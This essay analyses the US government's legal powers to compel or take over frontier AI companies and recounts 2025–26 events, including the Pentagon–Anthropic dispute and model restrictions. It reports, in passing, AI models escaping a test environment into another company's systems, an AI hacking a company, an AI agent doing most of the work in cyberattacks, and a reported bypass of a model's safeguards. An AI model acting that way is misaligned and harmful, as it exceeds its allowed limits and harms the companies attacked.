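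The Defense Production Act's main remaining powers to compel companies are in Title I. The president can make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. He can do this without a war or a declared emergency if he judges the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act's definition of national defense, quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes energy production, homeland security and space. Officials interpret this definition broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the Energy Department used the act's separate spending powers to put $42 million into a gas pipeline.

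The government's strongest claim on an AI company would be for priority access to a model the company already sells. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers that power well established. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), he examines two more ambitious demands that the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic might have involved.

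One is for the same model without the company's limits on how customers may use it. The government could argue that it wants an existing product on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The company could argue that the limits are part of the product and that it sells no version without them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the act's application to AI, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording slightly favors the government.

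The other demand, to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks, looks much more like ordering a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them order new products, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that Congress would have needed to authorize this clearly. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The government's best reply is that the act defines services to include developing critical technology. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's training choices as expression. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said either demand would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA."

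Model weights don't fit clearly into either of these cases. They already exist, so nobody would have to build anything, but a company that sells only access to its models does not supply its weights to anyone. Officials could use the act's information-gathering power, which President Biden used, to get a report about the weights, but probably not the weights themselves.

The act does not plainly authorize the president to order a company to stop training. The president might get the same result by allocating chips or data centers to other work. In 1942 the government used its wartime allocation powers to close gold mines and free their workers and machinery for the war. The mine owners sued, and in a dissent in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Judge Laramore wrote that the president had no authority to close a business directly but could allocate materials away from it. By this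 reasoning, an order that sent an AI company's chips elsewhere would be easier to defend than one that directly banned a training run.

Title I may also be unavailable when a crisis begins. A clause in *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), part of a stopgap spending law, extended it to December 11, 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that, as of November 30, Congress had still not passed another such law. The act has lapsed before, for most of a year in 1990 and 1991 and again in autumn 2025.

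A pending bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but make Title I harder to use. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president could invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Title I has no such requirement now, although a president could meet the new one by signing a declaration of national emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April.

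### Other standby powers

One of the seizure laws that Truman declined to use in 1952 is still in force, and it comes closer to a takeover power than the Defense Production Act does. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of Industry* section lets the president order a company to produce goods that the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program need. If the company refuses, the government can take possession of its plant and run it. The law requires neither war nor a declared emergency. But for orders above $25 million, the president must notify Congress and then wait 60 days, which makes the law poorly suited to the first day of a crisis. Lawyers could also dispute whether an AI model counts as one of the "articles or materials" it covers.

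The president would have a stronger law in wartime. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" and lets the government seize the plants of companies that refuse its orders. It covers products a company is capable of making as well as those it usually makes, so it might settle the argument over retraining in the government's favor.

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over communications networks. If he proclaims a national emergency, he can close radio stations or have the government use them. He can do the same with wire networks only in a war or under threat of war. He might be able to cut a data center off from its customers, but the section doesn't cover building or changing software. Even applying it to the internet would be controversial.

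The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This condition is easy to meet in practice, since dozens of emergencies are in force and the oldest dates from 1979. The president could forbid a company to send its model weights abroad or serve certain foreign customers, but the act would be much harder to apply to a purely domestic training run. Lawyers disagree about how useful it would be. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists it among the most promising laws for overseeing AI, while Lawfare dismisses it as a basis for making companies submit models for vetting. The Supreme Court made broad readings of the act riskier in early 2026 when it struck down most of President Trump's emergency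 tariffs.

The government can impose a secrecy order on a patent application without a war or emergency. The order stops the inventor from publishing or disclosing the invention, usually for a year at a time. It cannot cover training methods that a company keeps as trade secrets and never tries to patent.

The table gives a rough reading of what each law could make an AI company do.

| Law | War or emergency needed? | Supply a model | Alter a model | Stop training | Hand over weights |
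|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | Yes, if it already sells the model | Disputed | Perhaps, by diverting chips | Disputed |
| Peacetime plant seizure law | No | Perhaps, for military use | Doubtful | Only by seizing the facility | Perhaps |
| Wartime plant seizure law | War, or imminent war | Probably | Perhaps | Only by seizing the facility | Perhaps |
| Communications Act, section 606 | Emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | No | No | No, but might cut connections | No |
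| Emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Unlikely | No | Only with a foreign link, if at all | No, but could block transfers abroad |
| Patent secrecy orders | No | No | No | No | No |

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. The owner can sue for the money afterwards, so the duty to pay rarely stops a seizure at the time.

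Temporary control can be expensive too. After the government seized the coal mines in 1943, one owner, Pewee Coal, sued over wage increases it had paid on government orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the government had taken the mine and owed the company $2,241.26 for those costs. In a 1949 case about a laundry in Omaha that the Army had taken over, the Court held that the government might have to pay for the customers the business lost as well as for the use of the building. A leading AI company's customers would be worth far more than the laundry's.

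The Supreme Court ruled differently on the gold mines in 1958, deciding that the government owed the owners nothing because it had closed the mines without taking possession of them. If courts followed that precedent, stopping a training run might cost the government nothing, while running the company for a few months could cost billions of dollars. This would push officials toward commands whose costs don't appear in any budget, as Higgs would expect. However, the gold mine case arose from a world war, and courts have since found that some regulations go far enough to require payment.

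Copying a company's model weights would probably count as a taking, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. The compensation owed is hard to estimate because the company would still have its own copy, so its loss would depend largely on whether the government kept the weights secret and how it used them.

### What would need a new law

While Title I is in force, the president can give the government priority access to an existing model without a new law. He could also try to change the terms of use or force the company to retrain the model, but the company would probably sue immediately.

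The plant seizure laws might let the government operate part of an AI company to produce something for the armed forces. None of them clearly lets the government run a company because its research is dangerous to the public, which is the reason most writers on AI give for a takeover. A president who acted without a statute would be relying on much the same inherent power that the Supreme Court rejected in 1952. The president might have a better chance in court during an actual attack, when judges would hesitate to interfere.

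The government would almost certainly need an act of Congress to force a takeover, because none of these laws lets the president compel shareholders to sell an American company. The Defense Production Act lets the government pay for investments that a company agrees to, but the Congressional Research Service notes that purchases and subsidies under the act above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall require an act of Congress. The act's fund can carry over no more than $750 million a year. The pending bill would raise that limit to only $2 billion, far less than a frontier AI company is worth.

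In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at an AI laboratory, thinks these details matter little because a "sufficiently motivated sovereign" can change the law. Britain did so quickly to nationalize Northern Rock, but its government controlled Parliament, whereas Congress refused Truman in wartime. If Congress wanted a president to be able to run an AI company from the first day of an emergency, it would have to pass a standby law beforehand, as it did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008.

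## How governments have moved on AI companies since 2025

By early December 2026, no president had used these emergency laws to run an AI company, but the US government had become a chipmaker's largest shareholder. It had threatened one AI developer with compulsion, blacklisted it, and later caused it to switch off its two best models. It had also obtained a growing number of voluntary promises from the industry.

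The first move was down the ladder of control. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety-test results.

### Shares in Intel and other companies

Seven months later the government acquired 433 million Intel shares, at a little over $20 each. Klaassen lists chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy among the industries in which the government had bought stakes by November 2026. Part ownership is the fourth rung, so the government had reached a higher rung in chips than in AI itself.

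No alarm or actual harm preceded the purchases. They also gave officials little control over AI developers, since Nvidia, not Intel, dominated the market for AI chips. Klaassen objects that the government has no exit strategy. By contrast, the officials who rescued banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009 intended to sell the government's stakes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic began over a contract term. American intelligence and defense agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The military had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for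 Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, explains that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

In the fall of 2025 the Department of War discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing surveillance law did not account for AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

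Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that a company essential to national security under the second was a danger to it.

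Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military and some other agencies. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he signed a formal designation.

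Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation and had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also accused it of demanding a role in approving operations. He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits.

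Anthropic answered that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut this, and by August the government had backed away from its claim and relied mainly on a lack of trust. Michael also kept negotiating after the designation. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

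The blacklisting is hard to place on the ladder of control because it only took customers away from Anthropic and gave officials no power to direct the company. An order under the Defense Production Act would have reached the second rung, or gone beyond it if it had rewritten the company's terms. Hegseth made both threats because Anthropic would not accept his terms, not in response to an alarm or a harm.

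When Commercial Cable refused to cooperate, Postmaster General Burleson took the business away from its managers because he wanted those particular cables. Hegseth, by contrast, believed he could buy AI elsewhere. Competition between AI companies may therefore protect them from a takeover, but it also means a government loses less by punishing one of them.

### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one designation while it heard the case. The court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"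 against interfering with military supply "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that he also said officials normally reserve supply-risk labels for companies from adversary countries.

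Judge Rita Lin of the California court largely agreed with that argument when she struck down the other designation on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law Hegseth used dates from 2010 and concerns sabotage by an adversary. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but saw no evidence that officials feared sabotage. Anthropic said it was pleased and wanted to keep working productively with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

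Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On October 13 it asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.

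The war probably did more to help the government in court than to cause the dispute. The Pentagon first demanded the new terms as part of a planned deployment, but the judges who refused to suspend the designation cited the war as a reason for restraint. This fits Higgs's view that courts defer to the government in a crisis. Yet the government did not take over the supplier, even though it was at war and the supplier it valued had refused its terms.

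### Mythos and the June order

On April 7, the day before the appeals court's first ruling, Anthropic announced that it would provide its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic said that a preview version had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

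This alarm led the government to deal again with Anthropic, which it had just banned. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, and on April 17 Amodei and the White House discussed working together. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos around the same time. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that by early June the NSA was reportedly using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency.

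Officials took longer to decide what to ask of the whole industry. The Commerce Department announced on its website that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but soon took the page down. The White House withdrew a draft executive order in late May and issued a slightly modified version on June 2. The order set up a voluntary 30-day period for developers to give the government access to a new model before release, with classified testing and protection for company secrets.

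Alarm over Mythos prompted the order, which reached the first rung only in a weak form. Triolo expected safety advocates to find it too weak without mandatory testing, and opponents of regulation to worry that it would make government gatekeeping seem normal.

### Talks on public stakes

Three days after the order, Trump said he wanted to discuss the government taking stakes in AI companies. On June 10 he said he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" to talk about "giving back something to the public". In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, almost five times the value of the Intel deal.

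Trump presented the idea as a way to make the public rich. The reports described OpenAI's offer as an attempt to reduce political pressure. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), an opinion column that collects these reports, describes the offer as closer to a payment for being left alone and raises the question of how the money would ever reach the public.

A stake would put the government on the fourth rung, but as of July these were still proposals, and they did not follow an alarm or a harm. A 5 percent holding would give officials little formal control, though a president who can restrict a company's products may not need shareholder votes to influence it.

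### The Fable 5 directive

The strongest measure came on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licenses to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Customers in allied countries, including some governments, lost access without notice, and their contracts offered no remedy.

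The government gave no details about the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic thought the workaround was too limited to justify the directive. Triolo suspects that several agencies improvised the decision together. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud computing business had alerted officials, and Triolo expects cloud companies to become something like regulators of the models they host.

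The directive reached the third rung, and the government justified it by citing possible misuse of a new AI model. An older model had already been used to do real harm. In November 2025, seven months before the directive, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. The AI had done an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

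The government later relaxed the directive, and over the summer it extended its influence to OpenAI's customers through requests and a voluntary framework.

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August Meta reported that its AI had hacked another company. Neither incident seems to have led to a directive like the one against Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure to contain a model during testing, which rules about public release do little to prevent.

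### The September accord

On September 29 leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). In December the White House announced the first deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

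The accord is weaker than a reporting duty because the companies agreed to it and are checked by auditors they hire, rather than by government inspectors. But its deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, and the June directive had shown what officials could do to a company that worried them. The accord had no single obvious trigger, but it followed a spring and summer of alarms and some fairly small harms, so it probably counts as a response to alarm.

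### The encryption findings

In early December, a new alarm about encryption tested this cooperation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic said unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged organizations to replace older encryption sooner, citing private disclosures from AI companies. That same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

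In a joint statement on Saturday, December 5, the companies said that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These were different from the weakness announced on Monday and did not affect the newer standards. The companies said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

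Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a statement issued alongside theirs that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". An unnamed official told Caputo and colleagues that disasters were less likely as long as companies and the government worked together in this way.

In 1981, academic cryptographers could choose whether to show the NSA their papers. Anthropic and OpenAI went further, apparently without an order. The government got early warning and a say over publication, but the companies also had their own reasons to keep the methods from criminals.

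### Which steps followed an alarm

| Date | Step | Rung | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2025 | Stakes in Intel and other companies | Part ownership | Neither |
| February 2026 | Threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic | Priority orders, never imposed | Neither; a refusal |
| February and March 2026 | Federal ban and supply-chain designation | None; lost customers | Neither; a refusal |
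| June 2, 2026 | Order on early access to models | Reporting, voluntary | Alarm |
| June and July 2026 | Talks on public stakes in AI companies | Part ownership, proposed | Neither |
| June 12, 2026 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Conditions on use or release | Alarm |
| June to August 2026 | Government influence over customers for new models | Conditions on use or release, formally voluntary | Alarm |
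| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Below reporting duties | Mostly alarm |
| December 2026 | Consultation on encryption findings | Reporting, voluntary | Alarm |

Officials restricted access to a model only after a warning. None of the steps clearly followed a harm, although AI systems had taken part in real attacks. This may be because those harms were small and barely felt by the public, while Mythos made much worse harm seem possible. Some of these classifications are debatable, since officials who read about the 2025 espionage campaign may have found the later warnings more convincing. In that case, an earlier harm helped make the warnings effective.

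The harshest threat against a company followed a refusal, and government part ownership came from industrial policy. A theory in which only wars and disasters trigger state takeovers would not explain either one.

Officials also responded to the alarms mostly with requests. Companies agreed to early testing, a limited set of customers and delayed disclosure, though no law required any of it, so officials had little reason to take over their management. It is harder to say what officials would have done if Anthropic had refused to switch off its models in June.

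### Proposals for power to block training

All these measures apply to models that already exist, but some proposals would let the government intervene earlier. In September 2026 Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

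David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. The objection has some merit, because a large company can afford evaluators and assessments more easily than a new competitor. But the waiting period would probably delay the leading companies most, since they are the ones building much stronger models.

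A government power to stop AI training would go somewhat beyond the third rung but leave the owners in charge. It would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The draft bill that Ackerman criticized in October is narrower because it sets a high threshold of deaths or damage.

### China

China has standing controls of the kind the United States has been improvising. Some, such as model registration, amount to conditions on release, so China reached the third rung through ordinary administration, without an alarm like Mythos.

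In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes how the Chinese state steers private laboratories by providing things they need. State-owned companies are expanding their computing centers. The current five-year plan covers model evaluation, government purchases of computing services and national monitoring of computing capacity. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. Official documents call for AI that is "self-reliant and controllable". Triolo takes this to mean that China should depend less on foreigners and that the state should be able to govern the important systems, not that it should own them. His evidence is mostly published policy documents, so he could easily miss pressure that officials apply in private.

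China's steering of its AI companies has also left them some freedoms that American companies lost in 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Beijing evidently allowed the release, a month after Washington had restricted Fable 5 over its hacking abilities.

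American AI laboratories also have closer ties to their country's military and intelligence agencies than Chinese laboratories do. Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military industry, whereas the NSA uses Mythos and the Pentagon fought over the terms for using Claude. Chinese analysts see that fight as proof that the US government will not let a company's values override national security. Many Americans assume that Chinese laboratories effectively belong to the state. These beliefs give each government a reason to tighten control over its own laboratories.

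Triolo names several events that might lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- An indispensable company resists state guidance.
- An AI system causes a serious security or political incident.
- A military crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan.
- An American laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Companies move their computing abroad, beyond the state's reach.

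Even then, he expects Beijing to start with stricter licensing, mandatory government access and more party officials inside the companies. It would formally nationalize a company only if these measures failed or the company had become both central and unmanageable.

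## How much the historical cases can show about AI

Most of the takeovers that writers on AI cite happened during a war or some other emergency. These cases alone can't show that the next emergency will probably bring a takeover of AI companies. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know how often emergencies lead to takeovers, which requires also counting the industries that went through emergencies and stayed in private hands.

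Even if most takeovers happen during crises, governments may take over only a small share of the industries that go through one. Suppose a historian finds 20 takeovers, and 17 of them, or 85 percent, happened during crises. If 100 industries went through those crises, governments took over only 17 percent of them.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) tested a claim by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had studied France, Russia and China and concluded that foreign threats, especially military defeats, helped cause almost all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol's theory required. She found seven serious defeats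 with no revolution in the next twenty years, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. She thought these cases cast doubt on the theory.

Sekhon replied in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that the same cases support a weaker version of the claim that military defeat leads to revolution. A revolution followed one defeat in eight, but by his most cautious count, only about one in eighteen of the twenty-year periods without a defeat had a revolution. Defeat therefore seems to have more than doubled the chance of revolution. Sekhon adds that this comparison could mislead, because weak states may be both easier to attack and more prone to revolution.

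The 17 percent figure therefore doesn't show that crises are unimportant. If governments took over 1 percent of industries in calm periods of the same length, a crisis would make a takeover 17 times as likely. A problem like Sekhon's also arises here, because the industries that a war disrupts most, such as railroads and aircraft, are also ones a state might want in peacetime.

A list of takeovers can properly test one claim, that they happen only in crises, because a single takeover in calm times would refute it. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, an article on research methods, recommends choosing cases by their outcome for this kind of test. Taken literally, the claim is false. Britain bought its telegraphs in peacetime, and Hanna lists two peacetime American examples. In 1939 the federal Tennessee Valley Authority bought most of a private company's power plants for about $78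 million, after the company sued to stop the authority and lost. In 1971 a new public corporation, Amtrak, took over passenger trains from 20 railroads, although they joined voluntarily and most were glad to stop losing money on passengers.

Hanna's list also includes only federal takeovers, because state and local governments seize private property too often for anyone to count. Its table of wartime seizures includes the two weeks in August 1944 when the Army ran Philadelphia's transit company during a strike by white workers against the hiring of Black drivers. The list omits the permanent purchase of the same system in 1968 because the buyer was a Pennsylvania public authority. Leaving out state and local takeovers probably makes American takeovers look more concentrated in wartime than they are.

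### Crises without takeovers

The US government took over very little existing industry outside banking during the Depression, even though unemployment reached about a quarter of the workforce. It also seized hardly anything during the Vietnam War. Hanna attributes this to the main union federation, which supported the war and helped prevent the kind of strikes that had led to seizures in earlier wars. If that is right, many of the earlier seizures depended on strikes as much as on war.

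The government can also treat related industries differently in the same crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, it took over airport screening but gave the airlines $5 billion in aid and offered them up to $10 billion in loans and guarantees. It received rights to buy shares in several airlines and mostly left their managers alone. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, 707 banks received public money through the main rescue program. The government could appoint directors at a bank only if the bank missed six dividend payments, and it took control of just a handful of large firms.

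The Second World War gives a rough idea of how often a crisis during a war leads to a seizure. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* reports 1,200 recorded strikes between December 1941 and late summer 1942. Hanna's table lists only six seizures for all of 1942, and at least one of them, Brewster Aeronautical, was over late orders. So the government seized a plant in at most about one strike in 200. But when some 500,000 coal miners went on strike in 1943, it seized about 3,300 mines at once.

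Governments at war have often taken control of railroads and coal but have mostly left shops and textile mills alone, so an average across all industries could be badly wrong for AI. The chance of a takeover in a major war could be far above 17 percent if officials came to see frontier AI as something like coal, or far below it if they saw it as one supplier among several. Even in wartime, the public does not accept every seizure. The museum cites a poll in which 60 percent of Americans disagreed with the seizure of Montgomery Ward.

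### Which would come first

Predicting whether a takeover will come before a crisis requires different numbers. Suppose that in any calm year there is a 10 percent chance that a crisis starts and a 0.5 percent chance that the government takes over the AI companies without one. Years in which neither happens don't affect which comes first, so only the ratio of the two chances matters. The ratio of takeover to crisis is 1 to 20, so the takeover comes first about 5 percent of the time. If the chance of a takeover without a crisis is 5 percent a year instead, the ratio is 1 to 2, and the takeover comes first a third of the time.

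However, a crisis may come and go without a takeover. Suppose that crises are short and that each has a 17 percent chance of leading to one. The yearly chance of a takeover through a crisis is then 1.7 percent, and a takeover in calm times becomes a much more serious possibility:

| Calm-time chance of a takeover, per year | Takeover comes before any crisis | First takeover comes in calm times, even if crises have passed |
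|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 5% | 33% | 75% |

The answer depends heavily on the rate of takeovers in calm times, which is also the hardest number to measure from the historical record. Wars are easy to count, but nobody keeps a list of the years in which a government could have taken over an industry and did not. Takeovers in calm times are also rare, so adding or removing one or two changes the rate a lot.

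The rate also depends on which calm years one counts. Suppose a historian follows twelve important industries through fifty calm years each and finds three takeovers in those 600 years of industry history, or 0.5 percent a year. If officials were seriously worried about the technology in only 60 of those years, and all three takeovers happened then, the rate in those 60 years was 5 percent. The same three cases support either row of the table, and officials were clearly worried about AI in 2026.

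The rate of takeovers in calm times also depends on whether a warning counts as a crisis. If it does, some takeovers no longer count as calm-time ones, and the rate falls.

The recent record of AI companies also shows little about how likely a takeover is. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and four years have passed without one. Four years without a takeover would occur 98 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 0.5 percent, and 81 percent of the time if it were 5 percent. Geddes describes a similar danger in an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that Chile would in time learn to control its inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after two unusually good years, and the next decade gave no sign that Chile had learned to do so.

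### What researchers make of the analogies

Even a perfect count of past takeovers would be useful for AI only if AI companies resembled the firms counted. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a perfect analogue. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. That makes them suitable for judging those proposals, but a poor sample for estimating how often states take control.

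He thinks the best comparison depends on how AI develops. The nuclear precedent is more useful if dangerous models need enormous resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, and less useful if people can build them on ordinary computers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some of these works caution that there is only one nuclear history and no way to see how it would have gone otherwise. The review still defends the comparison, because people can learn about a possible mistake from a precedent, or consider more policies because of it, even if it isn't a close match. Some lessons from the old takeovers don't need a close match either. The telephone case shows that a president can use a loosely worded standby power without an emergency, which would be just as true of a power in an AI law. Predictions about how often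 or how soon governments act need a much closer match.

### Which way the differences cut

The difference people in the industry stress most is that skilled staff can leave. jhallard writes that a handful of researchers can decide whether a laboratory is at the frontier, that California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move freely, and that many are already rich. Much of what they know is not written down, so the state could not seize it. Many of Frank Whittle's engineers resigned after Britain nationalized his jet engine company, so the problem is not wholly new. But the risk of losing staff makes a takeover less attractive, especially in calm times, when researchers would have other employers to go to and no patriotic reason to stay.

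This obstacle may be temporary. jhallard points out that the laboratories are trying to automate their own research, which would leave fewer people whose departure mattered. By late 2026, AI was already writing most of the leading laboratories' code. A government could wait until a company consisted mainly of executives and machines, then control it much as it controls a defense contractor. This approach, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience", would not need a crisis.

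Private capital makes a takeover expensive outside an emergency, but size alone did not protect the railroads, which made up about a twelfth of the American economy in 1917 by one estimate that Hanna cites. An AI company would be harder to value than the railroads were. The government based the railroads' rent on their income over the previous three years. Under that formula, a company that was losing money would get nothing, even if investors valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

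Dependence on investors could also help cause a takeover. In jhallard's scenario, government threats frighten investors away from a company that has promised to spend billions on computing. The government then has to rescue the company, and demands board seats in return. This is possible, but in 2026 Anthropic went through a threat, a blacklisting and an order that shut down its best models, and still attracted investors.

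In peacetime, an AI company's global customers are mostly a reason for the government not to take it over. Many of them can switch to a rival or an open model, whereas a telephone subscriber who disliked Burleson's rates in 1918 could rarely do anything except give up the telephone. Vermeer cites evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign firms when the government restricted exports of encryption. A seized laboratory could similarly lose the revenue that pays for its next model. That risk would deter the government less in a major war, because the government would be paying for much of the work.

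A trained model is a file, so the government could copy it and leave the company alone, which it could not do with a railroad. A foreign spy could copy it too, and fear of theft is one of the stronger reasons for the government to take control early. Several works in the nuclear review compare advanced chips with uranium because governments can track both. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does much less good once someone has released a model's weights.

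Officials also lack a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima, which makes early action less likely. Vermeer notes that a pause in AI development proposed in 2023 never happened, and that even many who signed the proposal ignored it. Since he wrote that in 2024, both officials and company leaders have become more worried. He also thought one incident could change the outcome if it made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks.

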